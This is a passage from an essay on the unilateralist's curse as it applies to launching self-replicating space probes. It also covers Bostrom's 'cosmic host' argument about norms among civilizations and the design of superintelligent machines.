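N may be larger than the number of civilizations, since small factions could launch probes too. In 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one landowner. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. One release of a replicating probe is also enough, because the probe copies itself.

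Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and could instead pool their evidence, obey an existing institution or hold a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974. They suspended some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

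Two of the proposals don't require communication, so civilizations that have never met could use them. A group can estimate how good a launch would be on the assumption that every other group has decided against it. In one version of the model, a group that knows it is one of four should launch only if its estimate is at least 1, although it would launch at anything above zero if it were alone. Alternatively, the group can imagine a vote and launch only if it expects a majority in favour. A group that sees no probes has a little evidence about that vote, because other civilizations capable of launching, if they exist, have apparently decided against it or failed.

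An imagined vote also requires deciding who can vote. If only civilizations able to launch can vote, the result is biased towards launching, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability. Bostrom and colleagues mention including everyone affected, but don't settle who should vote. For probes, everyone affected would include pre-industrial societies and perhaps the machines, though each copy of a machine would not get its own vote.

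The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one group can block something good. If a hundred civilizations could each destroy a beneficial fleet, it would survive only if the most fearful of them left it alone. The argument is therefore against acting alone, whether to launch a fleet or to destroy one, and does not always favour restraint.

Acting alone has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites that concession as a reason to reject their conclusion. The argument is reasonable for leaks and inventions, because people could later contain most of their bad effects, but it applies much less to releasing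 something that multiplies out of reach.

People have already had a smaller dispute of this kind, over sending messages to other stars. In 1974 astronomers sent a message from the Arecibo radio telescope towards a distant star cluster, and Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it could attract hostile attention. In 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. Two years later another group sent one anyway, to a star twelve light-years away. Defenders of messaging argue that any civilization able to harm us could probably detect us already. Neither side had the authority to decide for the planet. The dispute over probes would be more serious in one respect, because probes endanger people who had no part in sending them, whereas a message mainly endangers the senders' own world.

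Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that those others should have some say even though nobody has heard from them. He calls the most powerful beings in existence, whether advanced civilizations, superintelligent machines or gods, the "cosmic host", and argues that it probably exists. His reasons include the possibility that the universe is infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, and the possibility that we live in a simulation, in which case somebody built it. Such beings may have shared norms, and he gives two kinds of reason to respect them:

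- Prudence: our descendants may one day meet the host, or it may already treat us according to how we behave.
- Morality: a guest should respect the house rules, even odd ones, and beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about ethics.

On this argument, makers should try to build machines that would be good citizens among other civilizations, which Bostrom takes to include being modest and cooperative. The norms among civilizations would presumably forbid newcomers from using up others' suns, so a machine whose goals could be met with a modest amount of material would fit in better than one whose goals always required more.

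But the argument also counts against some restrictions. Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at working out the norms and following them. The host might then dislike long delays that could turn into permanent failure, though he sees less of a problem with short, self-limiting pauses. Applied to probes, this would support careful trials more than a ban. It might also count against locking a machine's design so tightly that it could never learn what others expected of it.

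*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and superintelligent machines want and whether their thinking converges. The idea also has a moral problem, because Bostrom allows that stronger civilizations might have more votes in setting the norms, and says we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. If the strongest civilizations agreed that anyone could seize pre-industrial worlds, their agreement might give makers a reason to fear them, but it would hardly make seizing those worlds right.

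The argument is more useful as a test of impartiality. Makers of self-replicating machines can imagine that probes of this kind are heading toward them, sent by a civilization a thousand times more powerful than theirs that doesn't know they exist. They can then ask what rule they would want that civilization to follow. Few would be satisfied with a rule that only protected the probes' right to evolve.
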